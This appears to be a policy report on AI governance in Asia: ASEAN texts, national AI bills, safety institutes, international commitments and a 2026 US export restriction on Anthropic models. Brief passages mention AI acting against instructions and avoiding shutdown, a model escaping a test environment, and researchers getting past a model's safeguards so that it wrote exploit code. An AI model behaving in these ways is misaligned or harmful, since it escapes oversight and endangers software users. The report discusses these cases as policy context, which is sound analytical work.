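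### Why ASEAN's AI texts are voluntary

Under its Charter, ASEAN decides by consultation and consensus, so any member government can normally hold up a text, or a single clause in it, at any stage. Officials prepare AI policy in a Working Group on AI Governance, and the digital ministers consider it at their annual meeting. The heads of government then adopt a few of these texts as declarations at a summit.

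ASEAN's members would find it hard to agree on binding duties because their AI institutions and laws differ so much. Singapore has its own AI safety institute. Myanmar has no AI strategy and, like Cambodia and Timor-Leste, no working data protection law, according to Fulcrum's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*, by a researcher at Singapore's ISEAS institute. Rules on speech also differ. Thailand punishes criticism of its monarchy, so Thai officials would define harmful chatbot output differently from Philippine officials. All the members can accept a voluntary text because each government can ignore the parts that don't suit it.

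Members can still bind themselves by signing a treaty. Fulcrum expects the planned Digital Economy Framework Agreement to cover AI in a chapter on emerging issues. But in November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said the agreement's two priorities were cross-border payments and common customs declarations, according to Elbalad News, an Egyptian news site. The agreement therefore seems unlikely to include rules on frontier models.

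### How the 2024 guide was written

ASEAN's digital ministers released the Guide on AI Governance and Ethics at a meeting in Singapore in February 2024. Neither Reuters nor the OECD's *Transitioning ASEAN towards the AI era* identifies who wrote it. Singapore is the most likely lead author, since it hosted the meeting and its own model framework shaped the text.

Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* reported in October 2023 that technology companies, including Meta, IBM and Google, had received the draft ASEAN guide for comment. Under the draft, companies would set up a way to assess AI risks, train their staff and take account of cultural differences between countries. Governments would pay for research and development. The draft had no category of banned AI, and it left each country to decide how to deal with deepfakes and misinformation.

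EU officials had toured Asia earlier that year to persuade governments to follow the EU's example, although the EU hadn't yet passed its own AI law. They wanted rules requiring technology companies to disclose copyrighted material and AI-generated content. Senior officials in three ASEAN countries told Reuters that the EU was regulating before anyone fully understood the technology's harms and benefits. A spokesperson for the European Commission said it wanted similar principles, not full harmonisation.

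The companies may have had little to change. The version they received was already voluntary and banned no uses, so this round of comments can't explain either feature, though earlier conversations might. Of the three, only IBM commented publicly, saying it was pleased that the guide aligned closely with the voluntary risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

According to an article published by the London School of Economics (LSE, 2024), the guide puts regional development first and does not favour any global power. This fairly describes ASEAN's motives, since it normally issues voluntary texts. But the draft's content was closer to the American approach of the time than to the European one, and all three companies that Reuters named are American.

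In 2025 the working group added a supplement on generative AI to the guide. ASEAN also adopted a Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025 to 2030, which sets out three levels of policy maturity, with suggested actions for each. Each government decides which level it is at. Brunei cited the ASEAN guide as a key source for its own voluntary guide.

### The safety network: a mandate and an address

Malaysia used its year as ASEAN chair to propose an AI safety network. In August 2025 ASEAN's Secretary-General looked forward to the network's formal establishment by early 2026 (Kao, 2025, *SG Dr Kao Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit*). The heads of government adopted the founding declaration in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October (ASEAN, 2025).

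The network has a mandate to coordinate by sharing knowledge, organising research and helping governments develop safeguards, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. None of these functions lets it demand access to a model or give orders to a developer. The leaders left ministers to settle the operating framework and a sustainable funding model, with Malaysia drafting the proposal. The US-ASEAN Business Council, which represents American companies in the region, described a plan for a dedicated secretariat under a governing council of senior officials.

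After the digital ministers met in January 2026, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, announced that they had endorsed the declaration and that the network's secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur (Bernama, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur*, 2026). Endorsing a declaration that the leaders had already adopted is a smaller step than approving a budget. According to Crowell & Moring's *ASEAN Digital Ministers' Meeting 2026* (2026), the ASEAN ICT Fund supports the ministers' other AI project, a dialogue between governments and companies. That money is not for the network.

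The network has a mandate and a host city, but there appears to be no public announcement of staff, a budget or an opening date. The target date for establishing it passed months ago. Until it has staff, it can't do the research or training it is meant to do.

### The four national drafts compared

The latest reliable information differs by country, so the table gives a date for each.

| State | Lead body | Instrument | Latest known stage | Separate rules for frontier models |
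|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Digital Ministry, through the National AI Office | AI Governance Bill | In drafting, October 2026; Parliament expected in early 2027 | None in the consultation proposals |
| Indonesia | Ministry of Communications and Digital | Presidential regulations | Awaiting signature, February 2026 | None reported |
| Thailand | Electronic Transactions Development Agency | AI law, still in the form of draft principles | Under revision, February 2026 | None reported |
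| Philippines | Department of Trade and Industry for the AI roadmap | National strategies | In early implementation, December 2025 | None reported |

### Malaysia

Malaysia's science ministry published voluntary AI guidelines in September 2024. The law minister, Azalina Othman Said, wanted more than that. She wrote to Gobind proposing that their ministries start discussing new AI laws, according to The Sun. The resulting bill has been close to completion for about a year:

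- **24 November 2025:** Gobind said that drafting was nearly complete and that the wider package of AI legislation would go to the Cabinet in June 2026, according to AMCHAM Malaysia's *Malaysia to Introduce Comprehensive Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.
- **March and April 2026:** A government body advertised for consultants to help write the bill, in MyDIGITAL's *Request for Proposal (RFP): The Development of the AI Governance Bill*.
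- **10 to 31 July:** The National AI Office took public comments on a consultation paper.
- **10 September:** Gobind expected to table the bill that quarter or by the first quarter of 2027 at the latest, according to The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected to be tabled in Parliament by Q1 2027* (2026).
- **5 October:** He told Parliament that it would come in early 2027, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia plans first AI law in 2027 as scrutiny intensifies*.
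- **28 October:** He said that the government was still drafting it.

The advertisement makes the first of these statements look premature. Four months after Gobind called the bill nearly complete, MyDIGITAL wanted a contractor to review existing Malaysian law for gaps, compare other countries' rules and help prepare the draft. The contractor also had to bring in a law firm and plan the consultation with regulators, industry, academics and civil society. The government now has a draft, which Gobind said would go to the Cabinet soon, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia plans to tighten regulation of AI tech*.

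The National AI Office consulted specialists before it consulted the public. From January 2025 it set up seven working groups with 170 experts from various sectors (Malay Mail 2026). A roundtable in Kuala Lumpur in November 2024 had already brought together officials, academics, companies and civil society groups to discuss AI suited to Malaysian conditions (Norhashim 2026). The public had only three weeks to respond to the July paper. Access Partnership's *Malaysia’s proposed AI Governance Bill* (2026) urged foreign companies to use that time, warning that the bill could cover cloud services, data centres and chips. Access Partnership is a consultancy for such companies, so it has a commercial reason to stress the risk.

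#### What the bill would do

The proposals cover developers, who shape what a system can do, and deployers, who put it to use. Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that one company can be both, and that a developer can be anyone who trains, adapts or later modifies a model, or builds it into a larger system. The bill would apply to systems sold, developed or used in Malaysia, and to any system used by a deployer established there, wherever the computers are. If a Malaysian hospital used an American diagnostic model running on servers in Singapore, the hospital would be a deployer and the American company a developer.

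Both would have to show "due regard" for five principles: human dignity, transparency, accountability, safety and data governance. They would also have to report incidents, including near misses. A new central AI authority would set the risk framework, investigate incidents and run sandboxes, and it could delegate powers to existing sector regulators.

The three risk tiers work differently from the EU's:

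| Tier | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Someone develops or deploys the system intending to cause harm | Ban |
| High | No such intent, but the system creates a risk of harm | Risk assessment, records, human oversight and monitoring |
| Low | No foreseeable material harm | Principles and good practice |

Harm here includes death, bodily injury, unlawful loss of a constitutional liberty and a breach of any written law. Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), a Malaysian law firm, notes that the list isn't exhaustive. Including any breach of written law could make the high-risk tier very large, because almost any general chatbot might produce something defamatory or infringe a copyright. The authority would weigh how likely and how serious the harm was, which may keep ordinary products out of the tier, but a company couldn't be sure of that from the wording alone.

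The top tier may be too narrow because its ban depends on intent. It would cover software written for fraud, but not a system that scores citizens' behaviour if the company running it sincerely believes this helps them. The EU, by contrast, bans particular practices whatever the motive. Neither law firm's summary of the Malaysian proposals mentions fines.

#### Whether it reaches frontier models

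The proposals have no separate class for general-purpose or high-performance models, and no compute threshold. A foreign laboratory could still count as a developer because it trained the model. The reporting duty might apply before release, since the bill covers a system's whole life from early development. But if a model broke out of a test environment in California, its developer could argue that nobody had yet put it on the Malaysian market.

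Gobind has gone further in speeches than the July paper did. On 5 October he said that safety controls, testing, monitoring and human oversight had to come before wider use of AI systems that are more capable, more autonomous or able to affect critical systems, according to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. On 28 October he told Parliament that the government recognised the risk of autonomous AI acting against human instructions and avoiding shutdown, citing reports from Anthropic. In the same speech, reported in Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan identiti*, he said the bill would focus on impersonation and false information.

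These speeches make Malaysia the most likely of the four states to regulate frontier models. The bill could require tests for dangerous abilities if its drafters wrote his remarks of 5 October into it. So far, the technical work consists of a safety testing initiative called MY-AISafe, an ethics code and a standards platform.

The ministry has also set up an AI safety institute with AI Malaysia, a state company that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim launched on 28 July. MyDIGITAL's *Official launch of AI Malaysia* (2026) describes the company's main job as speeding up AI adoption, along with building public trust. A safety institute that depends on such a company may find it awkward to publish bad results.

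### Indonesia

Indonesia has chosen to issue its AI framework as presidential regulations, which do not need a vote in parliament. Fulcrum reported in February 2026 that the government expected the President to sign them early in the year. It is unclear whether he has done so.

The Ministry of Communications and Digital wrote the 2025 national AI roadmap, which covers training, research, computing power and finance. The roadmap includes "sovereign data centers", so part of its purpose is sovereign AI. The regulatory framework is softer and lets authorities in sectors such as finance, education and healthcare decide which uses are high-risk. Neither Fulcrum nor the OECD reports whom the ministry consulted on it.

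As in Taiwan, dividing the work by sector would leave no authority clearly responsible for frontier models.

### Thailand

Thailand started drafting an AI law in 2023, using the EU's AI Act as a template, but made little progress for the next two years. The Electronic Transactions Development Agency, which leads the drafting, later explained that it had needed to adapt the draft to Thai circumstances. The agency consulted the public on draft principles in 2025 and was revising them in February 2026, with no clear date for a law.

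The revised approach keeps the EU's idea of stricter duties for high-risk AI but, like Indonesia's, lets sector bodies decide what counts as high-risk. Fulcrum explains that these bodies know their fields better and that a wrong classification would put needless costs on businesses. But two regulators could treat the same system differently. The draft also provides for sandboxes and an AI Governance Center, which might settle such conflicts if the law gives it the authority.

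Thai companies and agencies have voluntary guidance on AI ethics and, since 2024, on generative AI. The principles, as Fulcrum and the OECD summarise them, contain no duties for frontier developers. The EU AI Act, which served as the template, included rules for general-purpose models by the time the EU adopted it, so Thai drafters could have borrowed those too.

### The Philippines

The Philippines is at an earlier stage. The Department of Trade and Industry launched the second version of its AI roadmap in 2024, and a higher-level national strategy followed in 2025. Both are mainly about growth. The strategy sets a target of increasing the country's high-performance computing power 26-fold by 2028. The roadmap lists legal uncertainty and shortages of computing power and skilled staff among the barriers to using AI.

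Members of the Philippine Congress have filed AI bills, but the OECD's review, which covers the period to December 2025, lists strategies and no AI law. It is unclear how far the bills have progressed since then. The Philippines chaired ASEAN in 2026. In Manila that November, Malaysia called for China and ASEAN to cooperate on AI governance frameworks and safeguards, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026).

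### Privacy regulators, investors and foreign partners

European data protection authorities have argued that governments should put them in charge of supervising AI, and the idea is gaining support, according to Fulcrum. It considers Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand the best placed in Southeast Asia to try this approach. But Malaysia plans to create a new central authority, and Thailand plans a new centre. Malaysia's data protection commissioner keeps a narrower role that includes monitoring how smart glasses store and use people's data.

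There is a good argument for that choice. A privacy regulator knows how to check the personal data that goes into a system, but to supervise a frontier model it would also need people who can test what the model can do. Few authorities in the region have them. According to the OECD, Malaysia has about 0.5 AI professionals per 1,000 workers, and Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines have about 0.2 each, compared with 3.5 in Singapore. A new authority would have to recruit from the same small group.

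In 2024 Google committed $1 billion to a data centre in Thailand and Microsoft announced $2.2 billion for Malaysia. CSIS's *Beyond the Matrix* reports that Huawei and Alibaba Cloud are matching such investments. This gives ministers a reason to avoid rules that might lead investors to build in a neighbouring country instead. Direct evidence that investors changed a draft is much weaker here than in Vietnam, and Malaysia's proposals would cover foreign cloud services despite the investment its data centres have attracted.

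Trade policy may have more influence. In October 2025 Malaysia signed an agreement with the United States that discourages preferential economic cooperation with any country that threatens essential American interests. Fulcrum reports that a breach could return American tariffs on Malaysian goods to 24%. The agreement makes close alignment with China riskier for Malaysia, though it doesn't set AI rules.

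China offers ASEAN countries help with drafting AI rules as well as with technology. It has proposed working with them on AI policies, laws and compatible standards, according to Asia AI Policy Monitor's newsletter *#39 Asia AI Policy*. In September 2026 officials from China and all 11 ASEAN members met in Nanning and discussed regional rules on AI ethics and safety (VietnamPlus 2026). Two months later Anwar announced that China had agreed to transfer AI technology and train more people from Malaysia and other ASEAN countries. Chinese governance principles have had little influence on the region's texts so far. But Chinese models are cheap and open, and according to Fulcrum, their growing use may make governments more interested in China's rules.

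### Do these states only adopt others' rules?

There is strong evidence that the region's texts borrow their principles. They draw on the OECD, UNESCO, NIST and the EU, which is why the lists of principles in countries such as Brunei and Malaysia are so similar. Thailand began with the EU's law as its template.

The choices about legal form suggest more independence. ASEAN declined to copy the EU's banned uses while European officials were lobbying for their approach. Thailand accepted a two-year delay to rework its template, and Indonesia preferred presidential regulations to an act. Malaysia kept three familiar risk levels but made intent the test for a ban. Asia AI Policy Monitor says there has been "no Brussels Effect", meaning that Asian countries haven't followed EU law as they did on data protection. This is an overstatement for Vietnam and Thailand, where drafters plainly started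 from the EU's text, although neither country kept the whole model.

These governments may not have carefully considered every part of the EU's rules that they left out. The omitted parts include the duties for developers of general-purpose models, but the governments' published reasons deal with high-risk uses instead. They may have judged that they couldn't enforce such duties against companies in California or Hangzhou, or they may simply have been regulating the uses that their own ministries already understood.

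## AI safety institutes and international commitments

Japan, South Korea and Singapore each have a public AI safety institute, and China has an association that deals with such institutes abroad. None of the four can order a developer to hand over a model for testing. They can test models that anyone can download or that a company agrees to share.

### The four bodies compared

| | Japan | South Korea | Singapore | China |
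|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body | ETRI, a state research institute | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | A network of research bodies, including Tsinghua University and CAICT |
| Legal basis | No article in the AI Promotion Act | Article 12 of the AI Basic Act | No statute | No statute |
| Access before release | By agreement with companies | Mandate still unsettled in August 2026 | On request | No known arrangement |
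| Who can compel a developer | Nobody, under the 2025 Act | The science ministry (MSIT), if the AI Basic Act applies | Nobody, for frontier models as such | The CAC, for services offered to the public |

Comparable figures for staff and budgets are scarce. Japan's AI Basic Plan of December 2025 sets only a relative target for staff. The government is to roughly double the number at the country's AI safety institute immediately, using the size of Britain's AI Security Institute as the benchmark.

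In April 2026 the Cabinet Office published a working group's ideas for using those people. The institute would write guidelines and benchmarks, collect incident reports and build a proper test environment with other public agencies. It would examine new products from companies that have signed a memorandum of cooperation with it, and extend its tests from language models to agents and robots. If a product looked dangerous, the institute would pass technical information to those who could keep it off the market.

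Members of the group doubted that the institute could do all this. One said it had spent most of its first two years helping businesses, while the public wanted reassurance and the government wanted advice on national security. Another said Japan had too few people who can build trustworthy AI, and that companies lose the specialists they train to firms that pay more. The amendment outlined in November would give the institute a larger role, which makes both problems more pressing.

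South Korea's institute has the strongest legal basis, but Article 12 assigns it research and evaluation and gives it no powers over companies. In August 2026, Haggard and McKinney wrote in *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia* that MSIT was still working out the institute's operational mandate. They expect Seoul and Tokyo to make the most consequential decisions on AI governance for at least 18 months, because Europe and the United States have stepped back from binding rules. But they say much depends on whether the new institutes get technical staff, legal authority and access to industry. So far the institutes have little legal authority.

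### Two models in ten languages

The institutes of Japan, South Korea and Singapore belong to an international network founded in November 2024. The other members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to the UK AI Security Institute (2026). China is not a member, so its officials have to discuss AI risks with American officials in other settings, such as the dialogue announced in September 2026.

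The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run joint tests since it began. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second, which aimed to check whether a model's safeguards still work when people don't write in English, and to compare AI systems with people as judges of the model's answers (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025).

The testers chose two open models: Mistral Large, from France, and Google's Gemma 2 27B. They tested them in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking (using tricks to get past a model's safeguards).

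Participants translated the prompts, more than 6,000 in all. Singapore ran both models on Moonshot, its testing platform. An AI model then scored the answers, and people who knew each language checked the scores.

The network's report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), found that the safeguards worked better in some languages, and against some types of harm, than others. The AI judge's reliability also varied by language, so an institute that relied on it alone could mistake the judge's errors for the model's. The report recommends testing the judge's instructions more thoroughly, giving human reviewers clearer guidelines and adapting prompts to each culture. A word-for-word translation of a scam involving an American tax form, for example, is a poor test of how a model handles fraud in Nairobi.

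An even split of the prompts across nine translated languages and five types of harm would leave only about 130 for each combination. If a model failed 13 of them, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 16%. A small difference between, say, Malay and French on privacy could therefore be due to chance.

The exercise was also some distance from the frontier. Google trained Gemma 2 27B on 13 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula of six FLOP per parameter per token took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about a fiftieth of South Korea's threshold. The prompts tested whether a model would refuse harmful requests, not whether it could break into a network or avoid a shutdown.

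The participants also had unequal influence. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) classifies Kenya's part as "extractive collaboration". Kenya's team reviewed the Kiswahili answers and wrote that part of the analysis, but it didn't choose the models or define the measures. There is no record that it had direct access to the models or a right to repeat the test. Singapore built the tools and led the analysis. This division of work was probably the quickest way to test models in ten languages at once, but it left Kenya less able than Singapore to run its own tests.

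The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute says the aim was to build common practices for testing agents, so these results too are mainly useful to testers.

The network doesn't list the United States as a participant in either exercise, although most frontier developers are American. But the US hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reported that by then the network had dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. NIST (2026), which houses the American centre, promised to keep advocating for "U.S. interests" and good measurement in the network.

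### The Hiroshima AI Process

Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, when it chaired the G7. By December the group had agreed on guiding principles for everyone involved with advanced AI and a code of conduct for its developers.

The code lists 11 actions for AI developers. Under it, they should find and reduce risks before and after release, watch for misuse, publish what their systems can and can't do, and share information about incidents. They should also have a risk management policy, protect their models from theft, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. The remaining actions cover safety research, work on global problems such as climate change, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property. The code has no compute threshold and no penalties.

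In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 worked on what Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications calls a framework for monitoring whether developers follow the code. The OECD launched it in February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire on seven themes, from risk assessment to content marking, and the OECD publishes the answers. Nobody audits the answers, so the monitoring is weak, but journalists, customers and regulators can later compare what a company said with what it did.

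By the launch, 13 companies had pledged to file reports. Seven were Japanese: Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank. The others were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce. The OECD published the first 20 reports that April, including some from small companies that don't develop frontier models. No Chinese company was among the 13, so the reports do little to address the concerns the Japanese lawyers had in 2024 about outside developers.

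Governments outside the G7 can join the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group by endorsing the spirit of the process. The group had 59 members in November 2025 and 60 by February 2026, when Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi cited the figure in her message to the AI Impact Summit in India. Members meet and exchange information but don't have to change their domestic laws. Japan still promotes the process bilaterally. In 2026 India agreed to promote it through the G20, the OECD and the United Nations, according to NDTV's *PM Modi And Takaichi Deepen India-Japan Ties On AI And Technology* (2026).

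### What companies promised in Seoul

South Korea and the UK held an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain how the company would assess severe risks, which level of risk it would consider intolerable and what it would do before a model reached that level. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level.

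At least 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework by the end of 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is less clear how far the other eight kept the promise. They are 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. Naver, a South Korean company, is the only one of the five East Asian signatories among the 12. It published its framework within weeks of the summit and committed to evaluating its most capable models every three months.

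Publishing a framework is the easy part of the promise, because each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. In *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*, the columnist Olson reports that the physicist and safety campaigner Max Tegmark thinks the Paris summit should have turned the earlier commitments into requirements to test models before release and share the results. The summit instead produced a general statement, which the United States and the UK declined to sign.

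### Following one clause into Japanese policy

The first action in the Hiroshima code asks developers to identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout an advanced system's life, including before release. Its route into Japanese policy is fairly easy to follow:

1. The G7 agreed on the code in late 2023.
2. In April 2024 two Japanese ministries copied the matching Hiroshima principle into the AI Guidelines for Business, in a section on advanced AI. They also told developers of such systems to follow the code itself.
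3. In June 2025 the AI Promotion Act required the government to issue guidelines in line with international norms.
4. That December the AI Basic Plan told ministries to prepare those guidelines and make them widely known.

In about two years, the clause went from a diplomatic text to guidance with a basis in statute. A developer that ignores it still faces no penalty, as in 2023, though it now has a vague statutory duty to cooperate with the government.

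The example also overstates the influence of the international code. Japan chaired the talks that produced the code, and Takaichi traces it to principles that Japan put to the G7 in 2016, when she was communications minister. To some extent, Japan was adopting its own ideas after six other governments had approved them. Their approval still helped at home, because officials could present the guidelines as the international norm when companies complained about rules that existed only in Japan.

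The evidence from South Korea is weaker. Article 32 of its AI Basic Act resembles the Seoul commitments, since both require developers to assess risks throughout a model's life. In its guidance, MSIT expects these assessments every quarter, the interval Naver chose in 2024. But MSIT took its compute threshold from American rules, and similar ideas about risk assessment were circulating well before the summit. The commitments may have made the duties easier to accept, because companies had already promised to do much of the work.

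### Japan and the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 French President Emmanuel Macron hosted an online meeting on AI security with about 50 participants. According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, the leaders of eight countries, including Takaichi, joined, as did the US Treasury Secretary and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. The meeting closed with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, whose signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, clear responsibility for everyone involved, and better sharing of information and early warnings. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong, though nobody has yet explained how to enforce this.

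Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the declaration. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Tokyo laboratory Sakana AI (NTV, *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı*, 2026). No government in East or Southeast Asia signed, and neither did the United States, Google or Meta.

Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara explained Japan's decision the next day. He said the government was still considering its response in light of international discussion and shouldn't prejudge any approach at this stage, according to the Japanese technology site ASCII.jp. Takaichi had taken the same position at the meeting. She told the other leaders that loss of control and cyberattacks were cross-border security problems, but that there were various ways to make frontier AI safe, including different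 forms of oversight. She also said Japan was reviewing its AI law.

That review makes the stated reason believable, because a government still deciding how to supervise developers has some cause to avoid promising a method abroad first. Japan also had little time to study the text. Kihara told reporters that France had sent out invitations only late the previous week, according to Jiji Press. But the subject can't have come as a surprise, because Japan and France had agreed in a statement in April to deepen their cooperation on the risks of AI models (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

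American policy may have mattered too. France had spent September and October trying to set up a G7 group to test advanced models and share information on incidents, but the United States wouldn't join the other six members in a joint statement. A White House official called the proposal vague and bureaucratic, according to UA.News' *US rejects France's G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), relaying a Politico Europe report. Japan had reason not to side publicly with France three weeks after that effort failed, especially since it wants to host the next AI summit and needs the Americans to attend. This is a guess, as Kihara didn't give it as a reason.

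Because Japan has not signed the Call, it could miss the early warnings about dangerous models that signatories are meant to receive. The Japanese lawyers feared that their government would get this kind of information late. Sakana AI is part of the arrangement even though its government is not. The declaration remains open, so Japan could still sign once it has settled its own rules.

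## The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models and the responses in Asia

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered the American AI company Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers that evening. South Korea's science ministry had announced nine days earlier that the country's internet security agency would be able to use Mythos.

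### What the order said

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, which was for the general public, refuses many cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use Anthropic's models to find weaknesses in important software.

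The order came in a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying the models to any other country or to any "foreign person", with civil and criminal penalties for disobeying, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. It covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect at once, and Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off Americans too. Its older models stayed available.

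| Date | US decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for all foreign access | Both models off for everyone |
| 26 June | No licence needed for listed partners to use Mythos 5 | Mythos 5 returns to some US organisations; Fable 5 stays off |
| 30 June | Controls lifted | Fable 5 returns worldwide on 1 July |

The order therefore lasted 18 days. It may have lasted longer for foreign users of Mythos 5. On 30 June Anthropic was still in talks with the US government about access for its international partners, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

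Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown, gives two legal grounds for the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on new technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let the department require a licence from a particular company if its product might reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. The second ground fits the order poorly, because the order applied equally to the Russian army and to a bank in Singapore.

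The department also treated remote use of a model as an export. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had advised companies that using software over the internet isn't an export as long as the supplier doesn't hand over the underlying technology or code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. If the department's new interpretation stands, the US could require a licence for almost any American AI service that people in Asia use online.

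### Why the US acted

The letter mentioned the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence but gave Anthropic no details. The immediate cause seems to have been a report from researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

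Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Anthropic's own tests are right, the order denied Chinese intelligence little that it couldn't already get at home, at least for this technique. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the problem had led to the controls (Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

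The Washington Post reported that US officials had found a South Korean telecoms company with suspected links to China among the organisations with access to Mythos, according to 경향신문's *미, 앤트로픽 AI 수출 통제 이유로 K통신사 거론 촉각*. Anthropic withdrew the company's access, but officials had lost confidence in its ability to protect sensitive technology. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reports that WIRED later identified the company as SK Telecom.

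SK Telecom denied any ties to China. It employed seven people in China in 2024 and earned about $1.9 million there, according to a fuller copy of the Tom's Hardware article on SoylentNews. The concern was about its parent, SK Group, which has large interests in Chinese chips and energy. But the chipmaker SK hynix belongs to the same group and received access at the same time. The claims come from anonymous officials, so it is hard to tell how much they contributed to the order. They suggest that a foreign company can lose access because of what its sister companies do.

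### South Korea's brief access

The science ministry (MSIT) confirmed on 3 June that the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), which responds to hacking incidents, had joined Glasswing, according to Reuters. SK Telecom announced its own participation the same day. Reports also named Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, but Samsung told Herald Business that it couldn't confirm this.

The United States already had a say in who could join the programme. Anthropic reportedly needed US government approval to expand it, which delayed the talks, according to 머니투데이's *KISA, 앤트로픽 '미토스' 접근권 얻었다* (2026).

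The practical loss was probably small. Two days after the order, while MSIT was still checking the facts, Park (2026) reported in *South Korea on Alert as U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* that the Korean organisations had not yet put the model to any real use. They had also joined to use an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and it is unclear whether they could have kept using it. Anthropic said the order affected only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Lutnick's letter referred to "the Mythos or Fable models" in general.

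The political effect was larger. Ha Jung-woo, a former presidential secretary for AI, wrote that this happens to countries that depend on others' AI. He wanted South Korea to keep cooperating with other countries but have its own capabilities for emergencies.

### Canopy and the Korean "Mythos"

On 17 June a Korean non-profit, Project Plasma, launched a security alliance called Project Canopy. The cybersecurity company Theori had led the creation of the non-profit a year earlier, and Theori's chief executive, Park Se-jun, became Canopy's first chair. According to 동아일보's *미토스 막히자 한국형 AI 보안연합 나왔다…K-글라스윙 ‘프로젝트 캐노피’ 출범* (2026), it started with 27 members:

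- **Core group:** these members run the project and include Theori, the mobile carrier LG Uplus, POSCO DX, Hanwha General Insurance and Dunamu, which operates a cryptocurrency exchange.
- **Partners:** among them are Hyundai Motor Group, LG Electronics, NHN, SK AX, Kwangwoon University and several financial companies.

Canopy will give away all of its funds, about 3 billion won (roughly $2 million). The money pays for AI security analysis for open-source developers and others who can't afford it, and for public bodies including the courts, the weather service and the state procurement agency. Park argues that AI finds vulnerabilities equally fast for attackers and defenders, but that organisations differ greatly in their ability to repair them.

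Canopy's founders must have planned it before the restriction, probably with Glasswing as their model, because they couldn't have recruited 27 organisations in five days. Korean newspapers nevertheless presented it as an answer to the restriction. Canopy aims to spread the use of AI security tools, not to build a frontier model. If its tools run on American models, another order could stop them too.

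South Korea's separate effort to build a domestic model also began before the restriction. In August 2025 MSIT chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, NC AI, SK Telecom and Upstage, to compete for state support in developing general-purpose models. SK Telecom had therefore started work on a Korean alternative well before it lost access to Mythos.

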